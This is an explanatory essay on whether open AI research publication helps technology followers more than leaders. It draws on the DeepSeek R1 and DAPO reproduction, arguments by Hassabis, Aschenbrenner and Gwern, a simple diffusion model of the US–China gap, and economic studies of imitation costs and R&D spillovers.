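# Does open AI research help technology followers more than leaders?

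## What does a published AI paper give to a rival?

Open publication in artificial intelligence (AI) means releasing methods and results in papers, reports or code that anyone can read. Both companies and universities do it. In the best-known case, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), written at Google, described the transformer, a neural network design that most leading AI models now use, including those of Google's competitors. Some researchers, executives and officials argue that such papers mainly help rivals catch up, since a rival can copy a published method without paying for the failed experiments behind it. They usually point to the rise of Chinese AI laboratories. Critics reply that leading laboratories also benefit from open research, or that the rivals would have caught up without it. Much of this disagreement depends on how much a competent reader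 can do with a published paper.

In this dispute, the leader is the laboratory or country with the best AI models at a given time, and a follower is one that is behind and trying to catch up. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. In late 2026, American models are at the frontier. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten top places in the ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model was 18 points behind the first, compared with 4 in January, though a harder version of the test explains part of the change. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a performance gap of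 about 3 percent in October.

Knowledge also leaves AI laboratories by routes other than papers. Some developers release open weights, meaning a trained model's parameters, for anyone to download and run. Many sell access to their models, and customers can use the outputs to train other models, a practice called distillation. Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The dispute over publication concerns papers, reports and code, so open weights and distillation matter to it only where they supply what a paper omits or make the paper unnecessary.

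### How developers build a large language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token after another. A token is a word or part of a word. The program contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number called a weight. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time so that the predictions improve.

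The first decision is the architecture, which specifies what each layer of the network computes, how many layers there are and how wide they are. Nearly everyone uses some version of the transformer. Its main operation is attention, which lets each token draw on other tokens in the text (only earlier ones, in a model that writes). The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts these scores into shares that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into shares. Vaswani and colleagues show a trained network in which the word "making" draws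 heavily on "more difficult", several words later, which completes the phrase.

Earlier networks for text mostly processed words in order. The result for the tenth word depended on the result for the ninth, so a text of a thousand words took a thousand sequential steps, however many processors the researchers had. Attention handles all positions of a training text at once, so the number of sequential steps does not grow with the text's length. AI chips are good at this kind of parallel work. The finished model still writes one token at a time. On English-to-German translation, the transformer beat the best earlier system by two points on the standard quality score, with less than a third of the computation.

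Next, developers collect text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful or useless material, and decide how much code and mathematics and how many languages the data should include.

Laboratories can't be sure that an architecture or a data mixture will work, so they try their ideas on small models first. In the transformer paper, for example, the base model took 12 hours to train on eight chips. The team tested eighteen variations of it, changing features such as the width of the layers or the number of attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run side by side). They trained a larger model for three and a half days to get the paper's main result. Testing the variations was exploration, which covers the experiments, failed attempts and small test runs through which a lab learns what works. Training the larger model was execution, the final run that follows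 a chosen recipe and produces the released model. Both consume compute, the computing power that developers use to run experiments, train models and serve users.

The main training run, or pre-training, now takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

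A pre-trained model continues text fluently but is not much use as an assistant until it has been post-trained. In post-training, the model trains on example answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's own answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Where a computer can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the human rater, and many recent gains in step-by-step reasoning have come this way. Post-training takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour. It also involves its own exploration, as developers alternate between applying a technique and testing its effect.

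### What each kind of release reveals

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and then divides each of those further. The code includes separate programs for preparing data, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and running the finished model. A developer can release any part and keep the rest, so a rival can learn little from the word "open" alone about what it will receive.

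| Release | What a rival gets | What a rival usually still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, evidence that it works, some settings | The data, the failed attempts, settings at full scale |
| Code | The exact procedure, for whichever steps the code covers | The data, and the reasons behind the choices |
| Open weights | The finished model, to run, study and modify | The process that produced it |
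| Paid access | The model's behaviour | Architecture, weights, data and training method |

The transformer paper gives rivals more detail than most AI papers do. It includes the equations, the number of layers, the learning-rate schedule, the training data (a standard set of 4.5 million sentence pairs), the hardware, the time per training step and a link to the code. Its table of variants includes disappointing results, so a rival can learn from Google's experiments, without repeating them, that a single attention head does worse than eight and that two ways of encoding word order give nearly the same result. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that much less information is available about today's commercial models, because developers want to preserve their competitive advantages.

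Code gives details that prose leaves vague, because a program has to specify every step. How much a rival learns depends on which code is released. Meta released its Llama models with the code for running them but not the code for training them. A rival can use such a model immediately but learns little about how to make the next one.

Open weights give a rival a finished model that someone else has trained. The rival can run it, examine its internal workings, retrain it for another purpose and see its exact architecture. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release strong models in this form, and adds that few developers anywhere also release the training data and code. The weights contain no record of earlier attempts or of the proportions in the data mixture. Open weights are far more useful than a paper to a follower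 who wants a good model today, but the paper may be more useful to one who wants to build a better model next year.

Of these sources, paid access gives a rival the least information, because a customer sees only the text that comes back. Michaelov and colleagues note that the provider may also add hidden instructions to each request, apply filters, search the web, and sometimes combine several models. A rival who sees a good answer cannot tell which of these produced it. The provider may also change the model over time. Between March and June 2023, performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between versions of the same OpenAI models. Still, even without a paper, a follower can learn from a model's outputs that a capability is achievable, and can use those outputs as training data for distillation.

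### What papers leave out

Papers regularly omit their data. Developers often outline where the data came from and how they cleaned it, but according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), these outlines are typically too thin for anyone to replicate the model. Papers can also convey little of the engineering know-how, such as how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or how to notice early that a run is going wrong. Even when a paper gives settings, they may be values that suited a small model and may fail on a large one.

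Papers also leave out failed experiments. A footnote in the transformer paper credits Niki Parmar, one of its authors, with testing "countless model variants", but the paper's table lists only twenty configurations. The rest didn't work, and a reader may have to test them again to find that out.

Readers also cannot trust every result that is published. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several published reinforcement-learning recipes, all applied to the same small model. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on mathematics tests, but the re-test found no statistically significant improvement. Only one recipe, DeepScaleR, gave robust gains across the tests. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that published techniques also contradict one another, with little guidance on which to choose. A follower therefore still has to run experiments to find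 out which techniques work, though it has fewer to test than the original researchers did.

It is hard to measure in general how much missing details hinder a capable reader, but figures exist for one case. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step, along with a report on how it had trained it. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a project to rebuild R1 in the open, started from the gaps in that release. DeepSeek had not explained how it curated its reasoning data. It had also released no training code, so nobody outside knew which settings worked best or how they changed with the size of the model. The trade-off between compute and data was also unclear.

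A team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, another Chinese company, tried DeepSeek's method and reported the results in *DAPO* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to one mathematics problem, here sixteen, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. An answer's "advantage" is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable. DeepSeek had scored 47 points on a competition exam with this approach. The team started from the same base model and followed the basic method, but scored only 30.

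They closed the gap with several fixes, two of which show the kind of detail that papers leave out. When all sixteen answers to a problem are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, which happens more often as the model improves. The team discarded such problems, along with those the model always got wrong, and drew new ones until the batch was full. The other fix loosened a cap on how much an update can raise a token's probability, which is 20% by default. The cap never limits a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, and the model's answers soon became nearly identical. Raising the cap to 28% kept them more varied. With all the fixes in place, the score reached 50, in half the training steps that DeepSeek had needed.

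Seventeen points is a large shortfall for professionals who had the report. They made it up within about two months, but they knew from DeepSeek what to attempt and what score was possible. It is unclear whether they rediscovered DeepSeek's tricks or found substitutes. The test also covered only one exam and used a model far smaller than those at the frontier. Failed runs cost much more at full scale, so the shortfall there could be much larger. ByteDance and Tsinghua then published the repaired method, the training code and a set of 17,000 problems, so the next reader could start from a score of 50.

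## How does the argument run, and who makes it?

DeepSeek's report had gaps, but it still spared other laboratories the search for a method that works. People who regard publication as a subsidy start from this kind of saved effort, and their argument has four steps.

1. Finding a method that works costs far more than using it. This is an economic premise, which compares the price of exploration with the price of execution.
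2. Publication passes the finding on almost free. This premise is economic too: one more reader costs the publisher nothing, and the reader pays only to fill in what the paper omits.
3. Followers read more than they contribute. This is a factual premise, and anyone can check it by looking at who publishes and who uses the results.
4. So publication narrows the lead. This conclusion is about strategy, because it concerns the distance between competitors.

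In a hypothetical case, a leader tries twenty ideas at $1 million each and one works, so the method costs $20 million to find. A follower reads the paper, spends $3 million working out the missing details, and has the same method for $17 million less. It can put that money into a larger training run or into ideas the leader hasn't tried. It also takes less risk, since it knows before spending anything that the method works. Even a follower as talented as the leader would benefit, because it would have no good reason to repeat the nineteen failures.

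The follower's savings alone don't necessarily narrow the lead, though. Other leading laboratories read the same paper, and the publisher may also benefit, for example if outsiders improve its method. The conclusion requires an asymmetric gain, meaning that followers benefit more than leaders. Proponents argue that the gain is asymmetric because followers contribute little, so leaders get little in return for what they publish.

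Many of them also conclude that leaders should publish less, which requires two further assumptions: that followers couldn't get the method some other way, and that secrecy hurts leaders less than it hurts followers.

### Who makes the argument

In January 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told TIME it was time to start thinking about "the freeloaders, or people who are reading but not contributing" (*DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, 2023). He said this "includes nation states as well", and wouldn't name any but thought it "pretty obvious" which he meant. According to TIME, he suggested that the industry might soon have to end its habit of publishing its findings.

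Hassabis was objecting to an unequal exchange, which is slightly different from objecting to the loss of a lead. His objection applies equally to American and Chinese companies that read others' research but don't publish their own. It wouldn't apply to a follower that published everything it found, however fast it was catching up.

The same interview shows why the complaint is hard to act on. In early 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla, research showing that developers had trained many of the best models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same compute. DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, because less scrupulous firms might use it to release more powerful systems without safeguards. DeepMind went ahead, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". If he was right, withholding the paper would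 have kept the finding secret only while everyone else who knew also stayed quiet.

Three years later he sounded more regretful. In an interview for Albergotti's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026), he said that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some of their work as openly as before, which was "a shame on the one hand" but understandable. He said the retreat from open research and shortages of memory chips were among the things slowing AI down, and he thought slower progress might be a good thing. Staff at leading laboratories who spoke to Albergotti tended to think that secrecy makes no difference to progress, because people change jobs so quickly that companies might as well publish. If they are right, a leader that stops publishing loses little speed but also keeps little from its rivals. This applies best to laboratories that hire from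 one another, and American and Chinese laboratories may hire less from each other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who is now an investor, based a forecast on the argument. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that AI companies had published everything until a couple of years earlier. Anyone could read about the basic recipe (training large transformers on internet text), the Chinchilla results and many other gains in efficiency. He thinks this explains why so many companies have good models, and why model quality depends mostly on how much money a company has raised. But the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances, so he expected a few American ones to pull far ahead.

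Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. American export controls on AI chips raise Chinese laboratories' compute costs perhaps threefold. On these figures, one year of freely available algorithmic progress would cancel the effect of the export controls. Over several years, he expects a protected lead in algorithms to be worth 10 to 100 times more compute.

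Aschenbrenner cites nuclear physics as a precedent. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to withhold their results on fission so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them. Most of them refused, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner thinks the physicists changed their minds just in time. For AI, he recommends tighter security against spies, since he says publication has already largely stopped. He concedes that this would slow research, but he would rather have a country advance at 90% of its former speed and keep its secrets than advance at full speed and lose them all.

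His forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because he makes an exception for secrets that leak. If the gap stays narrow after publication stops, he can attribute that to espionage, while a critic can conclude that the papers never mattered much.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, described the follower's point of view in a November 2024 comment on the forum LessWrong, reprinted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He was relaying the impressions of Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had met investors, officials and researchers in China. In Gwern's version, Chinese scientists are rewarded for safe, incremental work, but do world-class follow-up once someone has set a clear target. China therefore sees no need to race. "Fast-follower China" can let the Americans go first, catch up a few years later and profit by making the same thing more cheaply, as the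 carmaker BYD has done with electric cars.

Hsu's own account is less relaxed than Gwern's comment. In the discussion under Larks's *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (2024), a reader compared the comment with the transcript of Hsu's podcast. Hsu had said that the people he met were confident China would not fall far behind, and that the government had plans to provide the necessary data centres, chips and electricity. He later clarified that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier. People with such plans are trying to keep up now, so "waiting for American results" doesn't describe their strategy well.

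In his comment, Gwern argued against an American race for advanced AI and didn't discuss papers. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an edited version, he asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two. Its success would show everyone else that the goal was reachable, and they could then "borrow/steal/imitate" the result. On this view, a leader helps its followers by succeeding in public, whether or not it publishes its methods.

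Gwern came closer to the premise about costs in *The State of Chinese AI* (2024), where he described Chinese laboratories as "mostly just chasing Western taillights because that's derisked". The leader has already taken the risk, so the follower doesn't have to. But he was much less worried about this than Aschenbrenner. He argued that a laboratory that only follows will match any achievement after the frontier has moved on, so it will always be "just 6 months behind". He also thought that catching up might become harder with each increase in scale. He presented all this as a deliberately extreme case, and warned that he didn't hold it too strongly and knew no Mandarin.

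DeepSeek released R1 two months later. In the debate under a later LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, one participant said Gwern had been wrong because Chinese laboratories had obviously caught up. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Obsolete article, replied that DeepSeek's models were impressive but had not advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag roughly matches the pattern Gwern described, but it doesn't show that he was right about the cause.

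American legislators also talk about subsidies and openness, but usually in connection with joint research. In *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, called it unacceptable to be "subsidizing an adversary that exploits our openness", referring to research that American taxpayers fund and Chinese institutions take part in. His committee had found about 2,400 recent publications that involved both Pentagon funding and Chinese institutions, and roughly 4,350 more in an investigation of the Department of Energy. His bill would bar the use of federal research funds for work with organisations on government blacklists, but Chinese laboratories could still read every paper that American companies put online.

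Some members of Congress worry more broadly that China is taking advantage of freely shared findings to catch up in military technology and even gain an edge, according to AP's *China and the US have long collaborated in 'open research'*. Their concern is close to the argument about AI papers, but they propose limiting joint projects, tightening visa checks and ending some academic partnerships, none of which would stop an AI company from publishing. Abigail Coplin, a sociologist at Vassar College, told AP that open research also benefits the United States and that restrictions could drive talented people away.

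When the House committee turned to AI specifically, it emphasised other routes. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) lists four findings, which concern purchases of chipmaking equipment, legal purchases of AI chips, smuggling, and the fraudulent extraction of capabilities from American models.

### When does sharing change the gap?

Whether a published advance narrows the lead depends on how much it helps each side. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes this comparison precise with a simple model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how long an international agreement to pause AI development could last. In the model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader.

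In a simplified version, one unit of progress is what the leader achieves in a month at full speed. The leader advances at speed g, and the follower's own research advances at speed r. The follower also closes a share d of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader's work. This share is the diffusion rate. If G is the gap, then

monthly change in G = g − r − dG.

A follower that is far behind has a lot to learn from the leader and gains on it quickly. As it gets closer there is less left to copy, so it slows down. As long as the leader is faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles where both sides move at the same speed:

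G = (g − r)/d.

If g = 1, r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the gap settles at 0.6/0.1 = 6, or six months of the leader's progress. At that distance the follower gets 0.4 units a month from its own research and 0.6 from the leader, which together match the leader's speed. If secrecy halves the diffusion rate, the gap doubles to 12. But secrecy may also slow the leader, because its researchers no longer benefit from open discussion, and then the leader gains less from it. The table shows several cases, all with r = 0.4.

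| Illustrative case | g | d | Gap (months of full-speed leader progress) | Lag (calendar months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Secrecy halves diffusion, leader keeps its speed | 1 | 0.05 | 12 | 12 |
| Secrecy also slows the leader by 10% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 11.1 |
| Secrecy also slows the leader by 20% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 10 |
| Secrecy also slows the leader by 30% | 0.7 | 0.05 | 6 | 8.6 |

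If Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown is right, secrecy is worthwhile for a leader that cares only about the gap. With a 20% slowdown the gap is only 8, and with a 30% slowdown the leader is no further ahead than under open publication and is also advancing more slowly.

The last column, the calendar lag, shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. It equals the gap in capability divided by the leader's speed, so when the leader slows down, its lead looks larger even if the gap hasn't changed. A 30% slowdown, for example, raises the lag from 6 months to 8.6. Estimates of how many months China is behind, such as Epoch AI's, are calendar lags.

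The benefits of secrecy also build slowly. If the diffusion rate halves today and the leader keeps its full speed, the gap grows from 6 to about 8.7 after one year and 10.2 after two, and eventually approaches 12.

In the formula, sharing that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow the gap. If a paper adds 0.2 to both g and r, their difference doesn't change, and the gap stays at 6. If it raises both speeds by 20%, the gap grows to 7.2 because the leader was already faster, though the calendar lag stays at six months. Publication narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, either by adding more to r than to g or by raising d.

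In this model, a follower can never close the gap by copying alone, because it learns less from the leader as it catches up and would learn nothing once they were level. This matches Gwern's picture of a follower that is always a few months behind. To overtake, the follower must do its own research faster than the leader does. Critics of openness could therefore credit published papers with keeping a follower close, but not with putting it ahead.

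The diffusion rate d covers everything a follower learns from the leader, including through open weights, distillation, hiring and theft. Gan doesn't separate these routes, which leaves open how much secrecy would reduce d, and mentions publication among the paper's limitations as one influence on diffusion. If papers accounted for a fifth of d in the illustration, ending publication would lower d from 0.1 to 0.08 and widen the gap from 6 to only 7.5.

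Nobody has measured d directly. Gan set it at 10.6% a month so that the model's follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both targets are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, but this share is sensitive to the assumptions. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, raising the assumed lag from four months to eight lowers the share from 94% to 58%. In the full simulation, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the time needed to catch a stopped leader from 12 months to 14.9. The effect is modest because the follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own research, which secrecy about the leader's methods does not slow.

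Knowledge in the model also flows only from leader to follower, so a follower's discovery never speeds up the leader, even if the follower publishes it openly. Gan's equation therefore can't show that open research helps followers more than leaders, because that assumption is built into it. Removing the assumption would mean counting what the leader learns from followers as part of g. Suppose this made up 0.3 of the leader's speed of 1, and followers responded to the leader's secrecy by keeping their own work secret. The leader would slow to 0.7, and even with diffusion halved, the gap would settle at 6 again.

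## What does economics say about the cost of copying?

Kenneth Arrow, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave the classic account of the cost of copying in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated invention as the production of information. Unlike most products, information is expensive and risky to produce, since nobody can fully predict what research will find, but often costs very little to pass on.

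Information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge its value before seeing it and has no reason to pay after seeing it. A buyer who does pay can reproduce the information at little or no cost and undercut the seller. A company can instead profit by using the information itself, but doing so tends to reveal at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

Arrow didn't think patents could fix the problem. Suppose an inventor discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, the inventor would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. If a second inventor hears of the result and looks for heat resistance in chemically related metals, the first would have to charge that inventor too, along with anyone who benefits from what the second finds. No workable patent law could cover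 all these uses. Arrow therefore expected private companies to invest too little in research, especially basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research.

Arrow still favored openness, because once information exists and costs almost nothing to share, society gains most if everyone can use it for free. Restricting it also makes research less efficient, because researchers choose their next experiment better when they know all the earlier results. He concluded that governments and other bodies that don't depend on profit should pay for research. He was adding up the benefits to everyone, whereas a leader worried about its lead counts a rival's benefit as a loss. His theory supports the claim that publishers give away value, but it doesn't imply that they should stop publishing.

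### The advantage of waiting

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made a related argument about countries in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain, so they could borrow machines and methods that British firms had taken decades to develop. The more technology a country had yet to adopt, the faster it could grow once it began to industrialise. But modern industry needed a lot of capital at once, and the latecomers had to find new ways to raise it. Large banks supplied much of it in Germany, and the state did in Russia.

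A laboratory can gain more by waiting for another to run an experiment, even when the experiment is worth doing. In a simple example, two laboratories can each spend $4 million to test an idea that has a 50% chance of working. A working method is worth $10 million to each laboratory that has it, and whoever runs the test publishes the result. Testing brings an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 million − $4 million = $1 million. Waiting while the other laboratory tests brings 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, because the waiting laboratory copies a success for free and loses nothing if the idea fails.

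| Expected gain ($ million) | B tests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 5 |
| A waits | A 5, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

Each laboratory wants the other to pay for the test. If they can't agree on who goes first, the stable outcome is for each to test with a probability of 20%. A laboratory that waits then expects 0.2 × 5 = $1 million, the same as it would get from testing, so neither has a reason to change. But there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither tests, even though a single test would bring them an expected $6 million in total. If both kept their results secret, both would test, and together they would gain an expected $2 million after paying for the same experiment twice.

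Real laboratories make such choices repeatedly. *Strategic Experimentation* (Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris, 1999) models this situation with players who keep choosing between a safe option and a risky one and can see each other's results. Players are tempted to leave the experiments to others, as in the example. But they also have a reason to experiment early, because a promising result encourages others to experiment, and everyone then learns from those experiments too. In 2005, Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps analysed a version in which a single success proves that the risky option is good, and found that free-riding still leaves too little experimentation.

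In these models, all players start level, and each would prefer that the others go first. Free-riding favours followers over leaders only because a leader has nobody ahead of it to copy, so it must pay for its own tests if it wants to advance.

In the example, waiting and copying are both free. In practice, the first laboratory may win most of the customers before the second one has the method. Waiting would be the worse choice if this delay reduced the method's value to the second laboratory from $10 million to less than $2 million. Copying may also take money and time, both of which researchers have studied in other industries.

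### What imitation cost in practice

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation costs in 1981. As Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. For each product, they compared what the innovator had spent with what a rival would have to spend to imitate it legally. Both figures covered all the costs of bringing the product to market. For the imitator, these included applied research, product specification, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing.

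On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, it cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much. For about one product in seven, the imitator saved nothing. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's know-how, the detailed technical knowledge its staff had gained by developing and making similar products. Patents didn't disclose this knowledge, and rivals couldn't easily get it elsewhere, at least for a while.

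These figures count against the idea that followers copy for almost nothing, but saving a third is still a large advantage. In the example of the two laboratories, copying at 65% of the cost of testing would cost $2.6 million. Waiting while the other laboratory tests would bring 0.5 × (10 − 2.6) = $3.7 million, still far more than the $1 million from testing, because the copier pays only when the idea works. The chance that nobody tests would fall from 64% to about 53%.

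The average may also understate what followers save. Mansfield's team studied only products that companies had introduced, so the average leaves out the cost of projects abandoned before launch, which imitators also avoid. On the other hand, 14 of the 48 products had no imitator yet, and for these the team relied on the innovating firm's estimates.

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that much of the variation in imitators' savings depended on how much of the innovator's spending had gone on research. An imitator can skip some of the research, but it still needs a factory. If building and selling the product costs both firms the same, the imitator's saving equals research's share of the innovator's total cost, multiplied by the fraction of the research the imitator can skip. For instance, a saving of 35% could mean that research was half the cost and the imitator skipped 70%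 of it.

Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11%, and rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. An AI laboratory with an unpublished method faces much the same choice between disclosure and secrecy.

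Cheap imitation didn't generally stop firms from innovating, either. Outside the drug industry, firms said they would have introduced more than three-quarters of the patented products without patent protection. Mansfield thinks this was mainly because they expected to profit even if imitators appeared within a few years. This result is still compatible with Arrow's theory, which predicts that firms will do less research than would be best for society.

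### How pioneers and latecomers fared

Marketing researchers used to believe that the first company in a market keeps a large advantage. Surveys put pioneers' market share at about 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these surveys were misleading because they left out pioneers that had gone out of business and let successful companies describe themselves as pioneers. They used articles and books, many written when each market was new, to identify the first company to sell each type of product. They also identified the early leader, the company with the largest market share when sales first began to grow quickly. The table gives their results for 36 types of product.

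| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, but only five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. Ampex began selling video recorders in 1963, but the leading brand of 1990 came from RCA and Matsushita, which entered in 1977. The gap was much shorter in mainframe computers, where Remington-Rand made the first sale in 1951, IBM followed in 1953, and IBM dominated by 1955.

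This is good evidence that a company can arrive late and still succeed, but not that latecomers usually do better than pioneers, because a company counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded. The table leaves out the latecomers that failed, and there were presumably many. The study also measured market share rather than profit, so some of the pioneers that disappeared may have earned a good return first.

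Golder and Tellis also do not show that copying explains the latecomers' success. They list free-riding on the pioneer's technology as one of seven possible disadvantages of going first, along with changes in customers' tastes and the pioneer's complacency. They think early leaders succeeded mainly because they recognised an opportunity and committed large resources to it. Some latecomers also improved on existing products. Gillette overtook Star, the pioneer of the safety razor, through continual innovation, according to Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*. This fits Gan's model, in which copying alone never puts a follower ahead.

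### Who benefits from a company's research?

A spillover is a benefit from one organisation's research that reaches others who did not pay for it. Economists estimate its size by comparing the company's return on the research with the return to society as a whole. In a study of 17 industrial innovations in the 1970s, Mansfield and his colleagues found a median rate of return of 25% for the innovating company and 56% for society. The National Science Foundation paid two consulting firms to repeat the study with 20 innovations each. One found 36% for the company and 70% for society, and the other found 24% and 99%.

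Case studies like these may miss other causes. When two companies in the same field both do well, one may have learned from the other, or the field may have become more promising for both. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) addresses this problem by using changes in American tax incentives for research. A tax credit makes research cheaper without making the science more promising. If a company does more research because of the credit and other companies then do better, spillovers are a likely explanation.

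The study also separated two ways one company's research can affect another. The other company may learn from it, or may lose sales to a rival with better products. Learning was the stronger effect overall, and society's gross return was at least twice that of the company doing the research. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) added data up to 2015 and found that the ratio of society's return to the company's, for additional research, had risen from three to four.

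Spillovers on this scale support the second step of the subsidy argument, but they narrow a lead only if rivals receive them. A drug company's discovery may help a food company, for example, without hurting the drug company. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found that companies produce more research when they use it in their own inventions, and less when rivals use it.

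In the 2020 manuscript of their study, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer measured this by searching for patents that cited scientific papers from 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers. The companies published about 800,000 papers between 1980 and 2015. The study treated a citation from a company's own patent as a sign that the company had used the research, and a citation from another company's patent as a sign of a spillover. It gave spillover citations more weight if the two companies sold similar products.

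Arora and colleagues' estimates imply that a company publishes about 5% fewer papers two years after rivals' citations to its papers double, and about 5% more when citations from its own patents double. The effect of rivals' citations is almost twice as large in a version that uses tax credits, as Bloom and colleagues did, to rule out other explanations. Even so, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the citations cause the changes in publishing.

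A company can't easily avoid this trade-off by publishing only what it doesn't need. Papers that a company's own patents cited received 1.1 citations from other companies' patents on average, compared with 0.1 for the rest, so the research most useful inside the company was also most useful outside it. Apple and Microsoft, for example, were among the companies that exploited discoveries from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, but Xerox made enough from the laser printer to recover its investment, at least for a time.

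Two other results are less favourable to the subsidy argument. Much of the spillover went to companies that weren't close competitors. Companies with cited papers received an average of 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting by how similar the products were. A company's stock market value also tended to be higher when its rivals had published more papers, and lower when they had more patents. So companies that lose when rivals read their papers also seem to gain from reading their rivals' papers. The study doesn't separate leaders from followers, so it doesn't show which gain more.

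It also measures research by published papers. A company that keeps doing research but stops publishing its main advances, as several AI laboratories have, would look the same in these data as one that closes its laboratory. That difference is crucial to the dispute over openness because the first company still makes discoveries.

### Copying as a skill

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms build their absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge, partly by doing their own research. If they are right, a firm must already have paid for a research team to make use of even a free paper. Gan's model treats the follower's own research and its learning from the leader as separate numbers, but a follower that cut back its own research to rely on copying would probably get worse at copying too.

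Evidence on university science suggests that companies benefit more from the people universities train than from the papers they publish. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that people trained at universities helped companies to innovate, while advances in abstract knowledge alone led to little or no response. AI papers may be easier to use than most university science, because many describe a procedure that a reader can program and test straight away.

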